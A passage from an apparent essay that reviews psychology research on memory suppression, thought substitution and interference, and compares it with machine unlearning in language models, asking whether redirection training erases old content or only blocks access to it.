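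The baseline adjectives had no substitute nouns, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of suppressing a noun from the effect of learning a second one. A student who has learned both "porcelain doll" and "porcelain goblet" may find "doll" harder to recall even without ever trying to suppress it. Suppressing a noun 12 times caused hardly more forgetting than suppressing it twice, which might mean that learning the second noun caused much of the forgetting.

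When students recalled a substitute in the final test, they also recalled the original noun 56% of the time, so the substitutes did not simply replace the originals. When students failed to recall the original, they gave the substitute only 54% of the time. A higher rate might be expected if the substitute were blocking the original. But the researchers had stressed the original nouns and merely allowed the substitutes, so some students may have thought of a substitute without saying it. The researchers could not rule out competition between the two nouns.

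### Two instructions and two patterns of brain activity

Benoit and Anderson (2012), in *Opposing Mechanisms Support the Voluntary Forgetting of Unwanted Memories*, compared thought substitution with direct suppression, which means keeping a memory out of mind without replacing it with another thought. They scanned 40 people and analyzed data from 36, excluding two who moved too much and two who fell asleep.

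Benoit and Anderson had 36 people learn 36 word pairs, such as "beach" and "Africa". A third of the pairs were for suppression, a third for recall, and a third for a baseline. For each pair they would suppress, participants also learned a substitute, such as "snorkel" for "beach". Everyone practised both substitution and direct suppression, and was then assigned to one of two groups of 18. When "beach" appeared in red, people in the substitution group had to think of the snorkel. People in the direct suppression group had to keep their attention on "beach" and block out both Africa and the snorkel. Each person did this 12 times for each word, for three seconds at a time.

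The groups seem to have followed their instructions. People in the substitution group said they had concentrated on the substitutes, and they recalled nearly all of them in a final test. The direct suppression group recalled far fewer.

Both groups recalled fewer of the suppressed words than of the baseline items, and the amount of forgetting did not differ detectably between them. The same was true when Benoit and Anderson tested the words with independent cues. Because both groups had learned the substitutes, the comparison between the two methods is fairer than if only the substitution group had learned extra words. The problem with the baseline items remains, however, because they again had no substitutes, and learning "snorkel" may have made "Africa" harder to recall in both groups.

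The brain scans, which tracked brain cell activity through changes in blood oxygen, did differ. In the direct suppression group, the hippocampus, which people need to consciously recollect events, was less active when they suppressed a word than when they recalled one. The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active during suppression, especially in people who later forgot more.

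Benoit and Anderson suspected that the prefrontal area was inhibiting the hippocampus. They fitted several models of how the two areas might influence each other. In the best-fitting models, the prefrontal area's influence on the hippocampus changed during suppression. This influence seemed to be negative in the nine people who forgot the most, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive because it comes from so few people.

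In the substitution group, the hippocampus was about as active during suppression as during recall, as expected, since thinking of the snorkel also requires retrieving a memory. Two areas in the left prefrontal cortex were more active during suppression than during recall. Earlier research had linked one to retrieving a weak memory in the presence of a stronger one, and the other to choosing between two memories that have come to mind.

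These two areas worked together more closely in people who found it hard to keep to the substitute, and less closely in people who later forgot more of the original words. Benoit and Anderson suggest that a forgotten word no longer competes with the substitute, so the brain has less need to choose between them. People with more activity in these areas also had more in the hippocampus, which might mean that both memories were active at once. The scans recorded brain activity while people were keeping words out of mind, so they are better evidence of how people did this than of what happened to the old memory.

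*Separable neural mechanisms support intentional forgetting and thought substitution* also found that different brain processes can lead to similar amounts of forgetting. Researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people followed an instruction either to forget an item or to imagine something. Both instructions reduced later memory by a similar amount compared with an instruction to remember. Activity at the front of the brain predicted forgetting only after the instruction to forget.

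### Why substitution is the closer match

Practising the thought of a snorkel in response to the word "beach" is much like redirecting "Grumpy Cat" to "cat". In both cases, the cue stays the same, practice strengthens a specific new response, and success means that response comes up instead of the old one.

Direct suppression gives the cue no new response. Its counterpart among the methods for networks, if it has one, is perhaps the training that pushes activations towards noise. The drop in hippocampal activity, though probably the best-known result of this research, is therefore weak evidence about redirection. The signs of competition in the substitution group are more relevant.

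Benoit and Anderson also expected a closely related substitute to work less well. If some of the same brain cells encode both memories, strengthening the substitute will also strengthen part of the old memory. This was only a prediction, but it fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they compared anchors for image generators.

### How large and how dependable the forgetting is

Liu and colleagues found a gap of ten percentage points, which is larger than usual. In *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025) combined 500 results from 120 studies and found that people tested with the original cue recalled about 6% less of what they had suppressed, or roughly one extra word forgotten out of 16.

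Researchers often express such a gap as an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Clark and colleagues put it at 0.20 to 0.40, which is small to moderate by convention, though results varied widely between studies. The effect was larger when people suppressed a memory more often, and larger for events from their own lives or worries about the future than for words or pictures. Bachfischer and Harris (2025) point out in *Controlling unwanted memories* that most experiments use words or pictures. The usual figures may therefore underestimate how well people can suppress personal memories.

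Thought substitution caused more forgetting than other instructions when the test used the original cue, but less when it used an independent cue. This difference bears on whether substitution damages the old memory or only blocks access to it.

*Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and smaller meta-analysis, reached a similar estimate. It covered 25 studies comparing healthy people with people who had a psychological disorder or scored high on a related trait. The effect size for healthy people was 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.43. It was considerably larger when researchers told participants to use direct suppression or thought substitution than when they left the method open. Depressed people showed almost no effect, and anxious people tended to remember suppressed words better than baseline items.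 Stramaccia and colleagues warn that the figure for healthy people may be too high, because experiments that find no forgetting are less likely to be published.

In 2006, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues reported three experiments that failed to reproduce Anderson and Green's result using word pairs such as "ordeal" and "roach" (*Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*).

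Wiechert and colleagues tested the effect more thoroughly. After consulting researchers who had published on it and fixing their methods and analysis in advance, they tested 150 people over video calls, using direct suppression. With the original cues, the effect size was 0.03, and the results were about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. With independent cues, the figures were 0.06 and about six times. They had already excluded 15 people for not following the instructions, so disobedience is not an obvious explanation for the lack of an effect. The online setting may be one, since an experimenter on a screen has less control over what participants do at home.

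In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later*, Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) had 80 people in a laboratory suppress ten words ten times each. Participants recalled 87% of the suppressed words and 89% of the baseline items. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and a second kind of analysis supported neither an effect nor its absence. The researchers hoped recall speed would be a more sensitive measure, since a weakened memory might take longer to retrieve, but they found no reliable slowing.

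The half of these participants who had used thought substitution forgot no more than the half who had tried to clear their minds. The Texas result may have differed because the students there had learned their substitutes beforehand, whereas Wolsink and colleagues let people make up their own during the task. A substitute that someone has studied and then practised is probably a stronger competitor, and it is also more like an anchor that engineers have chosen and trained into a network.

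How well people follow the instructions explains some of the variation. Suppressing a word many times is tiring, and participants have little reason to want to forget a word like "roach". Liu and colleagues asked participants whether they had checked if they still remembered a suppressed word, either while the red cue was on the screen or after it had gone, and whether they had deliberately rehearsed it. People who admitted to doing this more forgot less, with both kinds of cue. Expecting a memory test made no difference to forgetting. These results depend on what people were willing to admit. People who find suppression difficult may also be more likely to give up and check, so the correlation does not prove that checking reduced forgetting.

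Niczyporuk reviewed this research in December 2025 and judged the effect relatively easy to replicate, noting that failures are a minority and that a large replication across several laboratories is under way. Wolsink and colleagues are more doubtful, and cite two further replications of the online experiment among the work that raises concerns. The average over 120 studies is hard to dismiss, though Anderson helped calculate it and unpublished failures could have inflated it. Suppression probably makes people forget a little more on average, but the effect is so small that an experiment with a few dozen participants often won't detect it, and most people can still recall most of what they suppressed.

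### Why white bears seem to come back

Many people have heard that trying not to think of something makes them think of it more. This idea comes largely from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who took up Dostoevsky's remark about trying not to think of a polar bear. In the usual design, which Niczyporuk describes, participants spend several minutes alone with their thoughts and give a signal whenever they think of a white bear. One group first has to suppress the thought and is then free to think about anything, while a comparison group never has to suppress it. During the free period, the first group often thinks of the bear more than the comparison group does, which psychologists call the rebound effect.

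Wegner proposed that suppression involves two processes: an effortful search for other things to think about and a nearly effortless check for the unwanted thought. When the person stops making the effort, the checking continues for a while and keeps the thought of the bear easy to bring to mind.

Another explanation, more relevant to substitutes, is that distractions can become reminders. Someone who tries not to think of the bear by looking at the lamp and then the window may come to associate both with the bear. Thinking of something else could therefore create new cues for the old content as well as weaken its link to the old cue.

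The white-bear and think/no-think experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. In both, people mostly succeed while they are trying to suppress a thought, although in the white-bear experiments a demanding second task can make the thought more frequent. Afterwards, white-bear experiments measure how often the thought comes up when people may think about anything, while think/no-think experiments measure whether people can recall a word when asked. Something can come to mind more often when people think freely and still be harder to recall when they are asked for it.

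The white-bear task is also harder. Participants suppress a single thought for minutes at a time, and because the instructions name it, they have to remember what they must not think about. In the think/no-think phase, participants see only the cue, and each attempt lasts a few seconds.

The rebound effect is also less certain than its fame suggests. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium effect on average, but 18% of the results in one and 46% in another went in the opposite direction. In the latter, the rebound was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. People's success at suppressing thoughts while they were still trying remained significant after the same correction.

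## The case that the old content is damaged or removed

Anderson and many other researchers who use the think/no-think experiment believe that suppression causes forgetting by damaging the memory itself. They don't usually claim that it destroys the memory completely. Some researchers go further with neural networks and claim that a network trained to give substitutes has forgotten the old content.

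### The inhibition argument

Anderson and his colleagues call the damaging process inhibition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a reminder starts to bring back an unwanted memory, people can stop it, much as they can stop a movement they are about to make.
2. Stopping weakens the memory itself as well as its link to that reminder.
3. The memory should therefore be harder to reach from any direction, and should influence people less even when they aren't trying to remember anything.

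Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*, support the first step by pointing out that people use similar brain networks to stop memories and to stop habitual movements. The second step is the disputed one. Someone who has suppressed "banana" whenever "cage" appeared may later fail to recall it because "cage" now brings up something else. Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy (2018), in *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory*, answer that people are also worse at recalling "banana" from independent cues, such as "monkey" and the letter b. However, Tomlinson, Huber and colleagues (2009), in *An interference account of cue-independent forgetting in the no-think paradigm*, think interference can explain this too.

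The third step needs more support than it seems to. People answer questions about a word faster if they have recently read it, even if they don't consciously remember reading it. This effect is called priming. In an earlier experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues describe, people with amnesia gained as much speed as healthy people, even when they couldn't recognise the words. Suppression might therefore damage the conscious memory and leave priming intact, as Anderson once thought.

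He and his colleagues now propose that a reminder can briefly recreate the original experience in the parts of the brain that handle sights, meanings and feelings. If this happens before the person stops the memory, inhibition acts on those areas too. Hu, Bergström and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences*, cite an experiment in which 60% of the unwanted memories came to mind the first time people tried to suppress them. If the proposal is right, inhibition would have had many chances to act on those areas.

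### Testing memory without asking people to remember

Priming can separate damage from competition. If "goblet" merely competes with "doll" as the partner of "porcelain", it shouldn't make a picture of a doll harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which people suppressed their memories of line drawings and then had to identify drawings flashed briefly in visual noise. Having seen a drawing before normally helps, but it helped less if people had suppressed the memory. This reduction disappeared when the researchers showed mirror images of the drawings, which suggests that suppression had affected the memory of how the drawing looked.

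Taubenfeld and colleagues tested priming for the meaning of words. Forty students learned pairs of Hebrew words, such as "safari" and "zebra", and then suppressed the second word of 22 pairs ten times each. Afterwards they answered questions such as "Is cider a kind of beverage?" as fast as they could. The questions did not include the original cues.

The students answered faster about words they had learned and left alone than about new words, an effect called priming. They were no faster about words they had suppressed than about new words, and the results for suppressed words were about five times as likely if there was no priming as if there was some. The direct comparison between suppressed words and words left alone was less convincing, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The difference also disappeared when the researchers included words that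 the students had failed to learn.

The same students then took ordinary memory tests. With the original cue, they recalled 89% of the suppressed words they had learned, compared with 93% of the words they had left alone. With a new cue and the first letter, they recalled 46% of the suppressed words and 54% of the others. Seeing all the words again in the category questions had not undone the forgetting, though it might have if the words had only needed a reminder. But the students could still recall about nine in ten of the suppressed words with the original cue, so the words were not gone from memory, even if they no longer sped up the students' answers.

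Wang and colleagues worried that students in this experiment might have recognised the words on the screen and answered partly from conscious memory. They therefore hid the connection between learning and test. Thirty people learned pairs such as "nylon" and "tape" and suppressed 12 of the second words ten times each. They were told that this was a test of attention and that the next experiment, a set of 60 puzzles, was about creativity. Each puzzle gave three words that all go with a fourth. For "measure", "worm" and "video", the answer is "tape".

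Twelve of the answers were suppressed words, 12 were words that people had learned and left alone, and 36 were new. People solved more puzzles when they had learned the answer and left it alone than when it was new. If they had suppressed the answer, they did no better than with a new one. Only six people noticed that some answers came from the earlier task, and leaving those people out hardly changed the results. A second experiment with another 30 people showed the same pattern.

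The researchers gave another 30 people an extra instruction, telling them that some answers were words they had learned and that they should try to remember those first. These people solved as many puzzles whose answers they had suppressed as puzzles whose answers they had left alone, and more than puzzles with new answers.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for this. People had seen "nylon" ten extra times while suppressing "tape", so when they thought back they easily remembered "nylon", which led them to "tape". In support of this, people in this group who remembered the cues for suppressed words especially well also forgot less, while the other group showed no such relationship. The explanation may well be right, but it implies that "nylon" still led to "tape" after ten rounds of suppression. People who looked for the memory could still use it, even though it had stopped influencing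 people who weren't looking for it.

Suppression doesn't weaken every kind of priming, either. People who have read "analogy" are worse at completing A_L_ _GY as "allergy", because the similar spelling interferes. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, suppressing "analogy" did not reduce this effect, so some memory of the word's spelling had apparently survived.

These experiments mostly used simple materials and tested memory soon after suppression. Hu and colleagues studied a more complex memory by having volunteers steal a ring from a professor's mailbox. Some of the volunteers then suppressed the memory of the theft, and in a later reaction-time test they showed weaker signs of guilty knowledge than those who had not. Wang and colleagues accept that they need more evidence from complex memories and over longer periods.

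### Does this apply to substitutes?

Taubenfeld and Wang both used direct suppression, whereas redirection more closely resembles thought substitution. Benoit and Anderson found that the two methods produce different brain activity, so evidence that direct suppression damages memories may not apply to thought substitution.

An indirect test gives some evidence that using a substitute damages or removes the old content. In a 2012 experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues discuss, people learned pairs such as "straw" and "hat", and some practised thinking of a substitute instead of the second word. Later they saw "straw" and said the first word that came to mind. People with substitutes said "hat" less often and came up with fewer other words related to that meaning of "straw". People without substitutes did not show this. But the test reused the original cue, so the substitute might have come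 to mind first.

### How retrieving a substitute could weaken its rival

A substitute might damage the old memory even if the person isn't deliberately trying to suppress it. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* describes a typical experiment in which people learn several foods, including bread and cherry, and then practise recalling only "bread". Later they find it harder to recall "cherry" than words from categories they didn't practise. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting.

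*A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories* proposes that a memory doesn't change if it stays almost inactive, weakens if it becomes moderately active, and strengthens if it becomes highly active. Suppose that "beach" brings "snorkel" to mind and also moderately activates the older memory, "Africa". Under this rule, "Africa" gets weaker each time this happens.

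*Moderate levels of activation lead to forgetting in the think/no-think paradigm* (2013) tested this rule with pairs of words and pictures. People lay in a brain scanner and tried not to think of a picture, while programs trained on patterns of brain activity estimated how active their memory of it was. Moderately active memories did worse in the later test, and highly active ones did better. This could explain why forgetting varies so much between experiments, since suppression could weaken some memories, strengthen others and leave the rest unchanged. The researchers measured activity but did not control it, so something else about those memories might have caused the difference.

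Lewis-Peacock and Norman (2014), in *Competition between items in working memory leads to forgetting*, found a similar relationship when people switched attention between two pictures held in mind. People later recognised the pictures less well when both had been about equally active in the brain than when attention had switched decisively from one to the other. *Retrieval practice facilitates memory updating by enhancing and differentiating medial prefrontal cortex* comes closer to redirection, because people had to replace an old association with a new one. Practising recall of the new association reactivated the old one more than rereading did, but by the final test the old one was less active than after rereading. This happened in a visual area towards the underside of the brain and not in the medial prefrontal cortex, so the weakening may be limited to parts of the memory.

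In *Retrieval induces adaptive forgetting of competing memories via cortical pattern suppression*, Wimber, Alink and colleagues (2015) tried to observe individual memories weakening. Their 24 participants learned to associate each of 72 words with two pictures. For example, "sand" might be paired first with Marilyn Monroe and then with a hat. In the scanner, the participants saw three-quarters of the words four times each and recalled only the first picture.

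The researchers later showed people half of the pictures again and recorded the average pattern of brain activity that each one produced. They then measured how closely the activity after "sand" resembled the pattern for the hat. For comparison, they used objects that people had learned but whose words had not appeared in the scanner, such as a pair of goggles. On the first attempt, the activity resembled the hat's pattern slightly more than the goggles' pattern, although the difference was borderline. By the fourth attempt, it resembled the hat's pattern less.

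Wimber and colleagues argue that losing a link cannot explain this. If "sand" had merely stopped leading to the hat, the hat should have become as inactive as the goggles, which had never been linked to "sand". Instead, it became less active than the goggles. In a final test, people saw two very similar pictures, such as two hats, and had to pick the one they had learned. They chose correctly for 75% of the competing pictures and 82% of comparable pictures whose words they hadn't practised. People whose brain patterns for the competing pictures had weakened more also tended to forget more of those pictures.

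Potter, Huszar and Huber (2018), in *Does inhibition cause forgetting after selective retrieval?*, doubt both parts of this argument. They suggest that people may have avoided thinking of the hat while letting other objects come to mind, which would also push the hat below the goggles. They also found that Wimber and colleagues had counted missing answers as wrong, although someone with no memory of the pictures would guess right half the time. Without those trials, the loss shrank from seven percentage points to five and was no longer reliably larger than the loss for the pictures people had practised. The brain patterns for those practised pictures had become stronger, so the forgetting is hard to attribute to weakened patterns.

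Potter and colleagues then repeated the memory experiment three times without a scanner and found no forgetting in any attempt. For the last attempt, they fixed the plan in advance and tested 48 people, enough for a better than 95% chance of detecting a four-point loss. Nobody scanned the new participants, so the brain patterns may still have weakened as Wimber and colleagues reported, but it now seems doubtful that this weakening made people forget.

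The evidence for retrieval-induced forgetting in general does not depend on that experiment. In *A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain*, rats that repeatedly retrieved one memory became worse at recognising competing objects. The loss extended beyond the place where they had practised and was still present after 24 hours. Deliberate human strategies cannot explain this result, because the subjects were rats.

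It is less clear how much damage redirection would cause. In Wimber's experiment, the competing picture was the newer and less practised of the two. In redirection, the substitute is usually new and competes with an old, well-learned memory. That memory might become so active that it gets stronger, under the rule about activity. This would be most likely early in training, before the substitute is strong enough to outcompete it easily.

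The theories also differ on which part of a memory is affected. In the model based on levels of activity, moderate activity weakens the old memory's connections to features it shares with the new one, so the two become more distinct. Wimber and colleagues think inhibition acts on the features unique to the old memory. Only this second process would directly impair what makes the hat recognisable as that particular hat. *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a recent systematic review, concludes that active suppression plays some part in forgetting, but that researchers have not yet compared it directly with explanations based on decay, interference or failed retrieval.

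### Forgetting a link

Eldan and Russinovich wanted Llama 2 to lose the link between Harry Potter and magic. The model still needs the words "Harry" and "magic" for other purposes, but its knowledge of the novels lies in how it connects them. Similarly, someone who recognises the names Napoleon and Waterloo but no longer connects them has forgotten something. So if training removes the model's link, it seems fair to call this forgetting.

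The new labels imitate the output of a model that never read the Harry Potter novels, so training on them is supposed to remove the old content. If the trained model responded to every possible prompt as such a model would, no prompt could bring out that content. In tests on 300 prompts, a score for familiarity with the novels fell from 0.290 to 0.007. On another 30 prompts, the average probability of words specific to the books fell from 24% to 0.6%. The second result is more informative, because a model that merely preferred a new answer might still have given the old one nearly as much probability.

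The mathematics of fine-tuning also gives some reason to expect damage. Training tries to reduce a loss $L$, which is high when the model gives the label a low probability. If the label is some word other than the old answer, then

$$L = -\log p_{\text{label}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{old}}} = p_{\text{old}}$$

where $z_{\text{old}}$ is the raw score of the old answer and $p_{\text{old}}$ is its probability. Training therefore pushes the old answer down in proportion to how probable it still is. This resembles the weakening of an active competitor in people, except that the push is greatest when the old answer is strongest. The push also fades as training succeeds. For "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", it would be 14 times weaker after 100 steps than at the start. Training largely stops acting on an old answer once that answer has become improbable, whether or not the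 weights could still produce it in another context.

The argument is sound if the network has only one route from Harry Potter to magic and training changes that route. In the linear store described earlier, redirecting the only cue for some content removed that content. A real network has many layers, so even with a single route, training might leave the old link intact and change the answer in a later layer.

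If the model has several routes to the same knowledge, it is wrong to assume that imitating a model never trained on the novels on the training passages means imitating it everywhere. The labels covered only the novels and some made-up discussions of them, so they could break the links the model used in those contexts and leave others working. Eldan and Russinovich found a few such cases. When asked for famous fictional schools, the trained model still listed Hogwarts, but said it came from the "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. It had kept the link between Hogwarts and fictional schools but lost the link to the right books. It also still answered "Mudblood" when asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents.

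Eldan and Russinovich note that none of this required reading the novels, and suggest that the model had learned it from other texts about Harry Potter, which their training didn't cover. This is plausible, but it means that the model had additional ways to reach the same content. They also suspect that the novels were an unusually easy target because of their many distinctive names. The method may work less well on ideas in a textbook, which have fewer distinctive terms.

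## The case that the old content stays and access is blocked

Since the 1890s, psychologists have tested what new learning does to old learning. In *Interference theory*, MacLeod describes how John Bergström had people sort 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on them, then sort the reshuffled deck with the piles in new places. The second sort took much longer, and people often followed the old arrangement by mistake. They hardly slowed down if the second deck had different words or pictures, so tiredness wasn't the cause. Bergström concluded that the old associations still existed and were interfering with the new ones.

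He was measuring how old learning hinders new learning. Redirection raises the opposite question, and psychologists spent much of the following century on it.

### Two answers to one cue

In the usual experiment, people learn a list of word pairs and then a second list that pairs the same first words with different partners. In an example from *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, they learn "moss" with "north" and later "moss" with "damp". Psychologists call this the A-B, A-C design, where B is the old content and C is the substitute. Nobody asks people to keep B out of mind. When later given "moss", people who learned both lists recall "north" less often than people who learned only the first.

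In the 1930s John McGeoch explained this as competition between the two answers. In 1940 Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin found a problem with his explanation. They varied how much people practised the new list before returning to the old one. More practice made the old list harder to recall, as McGeoch would have expected. But if "damp" was competing with "north", people should also have said "damp" by mistake more often. After a lot of practice, they did so less often.

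Melton and Irwin proposed that people were also unlearning the old list. While someone learns the new pairs, "north" still occasionally comes to mind. Because it is now a wrong answer, its link to "moss" weakens, much as an animal gradually gives up a habit that no longer earns a reward. Mistakes may also have fallen because people who know both lists well are better at telling which list a word came from, and so hold back "damp" when it comes to mind.

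In 1954 Briggs asked people for the first word that came to mind, and they gave the old answers less often as they learned the new list. This might only have been because the new answers came to mind sooner, so Barnes and Underwood (1959) asked for both words. According to MacLeod, people gave more of the new answers as training went on and still gave fewer of the old ones. They no longer had to choose between the two, so competition over which word to say can't be the whole explanation.

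Barnes and Underwood thought the old words remained in memory while the tendency to give them declined. Their test can't confirm this, because a word that doesn't come to mind is missing from the answer sheet whether it was erased or blocked. In 1971 Martin found that whether people recalled the new word for a cue was unrelated to whether they recalled the old one. If each new word had erased the old one or blocked access to it, people should have failed to recall the old words mainly where they knew the new ones. But some cues may be more memorable than others, which would help people recall both words and could hide a conflict between them.

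Recognition tests are easier than recall tests because people see the old item and only have to say whether they learned it. In 1914 Heine had people learn nonsense syllables and then other material, such as pictures or numbers. The extra learning made the syllables harder to recall but never harder to recognise. Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman (1983) describe a similar pattern in people told to forget certain items. Such people usually recall very few of these items but recognise most of them, sometimes as often as the items they were told to remember. However, Peixotto found in 1947 that new learning could impair recognition too.

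These experiments make it very unlikely that learning C generally erases B. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* also reports that the loss tended to shrink within a day or two, which is hard to explain if the old answers had been destroyed. But the experiments don't show that B is completely undamaged. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry, lists three things that may weaken while people learn the new list: the link from "moss" to "north", the link back from "north" to "moss", and access to the old list as a whole. People still know the word "north" in all three cases. If the link from "moss" were permanently lost, though, they would have forgotten what they learned in the experiment, just as a network might lose the link between Harry Potter and magic.

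How people practise the substitute may also matter. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* reports that people who repeatedly recalled the substitute, "damp", were later worse at recalling the original word, "north", from a new reminder. Rereading "moss" and "damp" together did not have this effect. If "damp" had only competed with "north" for the cue "moss", recall from other reminders should not have suffered.

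### Storage strength and retrieval strength

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish two kinds of memory strength. Storage strength is how well someone has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now. A childhood phone number may have high storage strength but low retrieval strength, while the number of a current hotel room may have the reverse. In the Bjorks' theory, storage strength can grow but never falls, so all forgetting is a loss of retrieval strength. Learning "damp" would therefore make "north" harder to retrieve without removing it.

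*Interference and Forgetting* argues that it is useful for memory to keep old knowledge while blocking access to it. An American who learns to drive in Britain needs to stop following American habits but will want them again after going home. A computer that overwrites a file loses the old version, whereas people can usually recognise out-of-date knowledge and quickly relearn it.

The theory assumes that storage strength never falls. Failed recall cannot refute this, because a defender could always blame low retrieval strength. Testing the assumption requires some other sign of what is in storage, such as recognition or fast relearning.

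### Finding a memory and then recovering it

People who suppress "doctor" whenever they see "plane" may later fail to recall "doctor" even from an independent cue such as "nurse". Anderson takes this as a sign that the memory is damaged. Tomlinson and colleagues explained how competition could instead cause the forgetting with both cues.

On this account, recall has two steps. The cue first locates an incomplete trace, something like "d_ct_r", and the person must then recover the full word from it. Someone with a word on the tip of the tongue has completed only the first step. When people see "plane" and suppress "doctor", they sit quietly for four seconds, but the cue may sometimes locate the trace anyway. They then learn to respond to the trace itself by sitting quietly. If "nurse" later leads to the same trace, this learned response again interferes with recovering the word.

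The chance of recalling a word is the chance of locating its trace times the chance of recovering the word from it. In a simplified notation, the second chance is

$$P(\text{recover}) = \frac{T}{T + O + 1}$$

Here $T$ is the strength of the link between the trace and its word, $O$ is the strength of the link to the new response, and 1 stands for everything learned before the experiment. The best-fitting values were 5.9 for $T$, if people had learned the word only weakly, and 1.0 for $O$. Without suppression, $O$ is zero and the chance of recovery is 5.9/6.9, or 86%. After suppression it is 5.9/7.9, or 75%. The chance that an independent cue locates the trace is 55% in both cases, so recall falls from 47% to 41% even though the strength of the old link does not change.

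If this is right, any new response should cause forgetting, even one unrelated to suppressing a memory. Tomlinson and colleagues had 84 students learn word pairs until they had recalled each one either once or three times. The students then practised recalling the partner for some cues, avoided thinking of it for others, and pressed the Enter key as fast as they could for a third set. The table shows how many words they got right in the final tests.

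| Test | Correct recalls during learning | Baseline items | Suppressed | Key pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | 1 | 73% | 60% | 62% |
| Original cue | 3 | 86% | 83% | 82% |
| Independent cue | 1 | 54% | 44% | 49% |
| Independent cue | 3 | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| Recognition | 1 | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Recognition | 3 | 94% | 95% | 96% |

Pressing a key caused about as much forgetting as suppression did. The effect on recognition was too small to distinguish from chance. The model predicts this because seeing the word removes the need to recover it.

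The recognition result is weaker evidence than it seems, because students only had to choose between two words, so even a damaged memory might have been enough, and scores were close to the maximum. Tomlinson and colleagues reply that the test was sensitive enough to show a benefit for words students had practised recalling. However, *Intentional Suppression Can Lead to a Reduction of Memory Strength* later found that people recognised suppressed items less well than baseline items.

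Bäuml and Hanslmayr also objected that learning a new response should increase memory-related brain activity, whereas scans and scalp recordings showed it falling during suppression. In *Reply to Bäuml and Hanslmayr*, Huber, Tomlinson and colleagues (2010) answered that their model needs very little learning during suppression. In its best fit, people learned 31 times as much from practising recall of a word as from suppressing it. Huber and colleagues also cited two studies in which the hippocampus was more active when people suppressed words they later forgot than when they suppressed words they later remembered. This could mean that people were learning a new response, or equally that the forgotten words had come to mind more often and given inhibition more to act on.

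### Pressing a key when the task is clear

The key-press result depended on an unusual feature of the experiment. The students had to learn by trial and error which cues called for which response, and after 19 rounds they were still right only 84% of the time. In *On the role of inhibition in suppression-induced forgetting*, Van Schie, Fawcett and Anderson (2023) suspected that students often started to recall a word, remembered that they were supposed to press a key, and stopped themselves, which would mean they were suppressing the word after all.

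Van Schie and colleagues first repeated the trial-and-error procedure with 80 students in the Netherlands. Half learned to suppress some of the words, and the other half learned to press the spacebar instead. Both groups forgot, with no detectable difference in how much.

Another 80 students did the same tasks with coloured cues. Green meant recall the word, and red meant suppress it or press the spacebar, depending on the group. The suppression group still forgot, but the spacebar group did not. The spacebar group's results with independent cues were 3.7 times as likely if pressing the key had no effect as if it had one.

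The order of the tests mattered too. Tomlinson and colleagues had always tested the original cues first. Across the two new experiments, pressing the spacebar caused reliable forgetting on the independent-cue test only when that test came second. Seeing "plane" again may have reminded people of the key press and made "doctor" harder to recall a few minutes later. This can't explain the whole effect, because in the trial-and-error experiment some forgetting appeared even when the independent cues came first.

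These results are strong evidence against the idea that any new response to a cue causes lasting forgetting, but they are less decisive against the model. The two groups with coloured cues had only 40 people each, and a difference as large as the one between them would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The model also requires the cue to locate the old trace during training. That may never happen when someone has 1.5 seconds to press a key after seeing a red word, but it probably does when they have to look at the word for three seconds without thinking of its partner. Van Schie and colleagues did not measure how often the old words came to mind, so they can't rule out this possibility.

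The model has other problems. Its fit to the original results was close but failed a standard statistical test. *Learning to Forget*, Tomlinson's dissertation, reports a further experiment that found no forgetting with independent cues.

Inhibition is now the better explanation for forgetting when people deliberately suppress a memory. But by the arithmetic above, competition could in principle also cause forgetting with an independent cue, so such forgetting does not prove damage. Tomlinson and colleagues claimed only this, and said that their results did not refute inhibition. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) treats both as major sources of forgetting. Interference also seems to fit redirection better, because redirection teaches a specific new response. Van Schie and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which learning new associations,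 without trying to suppress the old ones, caused forgetting only with the original cue.

### How training can leave the store alone

Training can meet its objective without removing the old content from a network. Fine-tuning could leave the weights that supply the old answer in place and add a small change that detects the forbidden topic and steers the network towards a different answer.

There are reasons to expect redirection to block access to the old knowledge rather than remove it. The weights that supply an old answer probably help with many other answers, so changing them enough to remove it would do damage that a preservation term penalises. A redirect that activates only on the forbidden topic would hardly affect anything else. Fine-tuning also changes a trained network in small steps, and once the redirect has made the old answer improbable, further training causes almost no change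 to the weights that supply it.

Engineers sometimes build such a detour on purpose. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models, describe a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small module after one layer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g(h)\,\phi(h)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activation, $\phi(h)$ is a correction, and $g(h)$ is a gate between zero and one. Training keeps the gate near zero on ordinary text and opens it on the forbidden topic. The network then stops giving the old answers, but deleting the module restores them all. This doesn't prove that ordinary fine-tuning, which has no separate module, works the same way.

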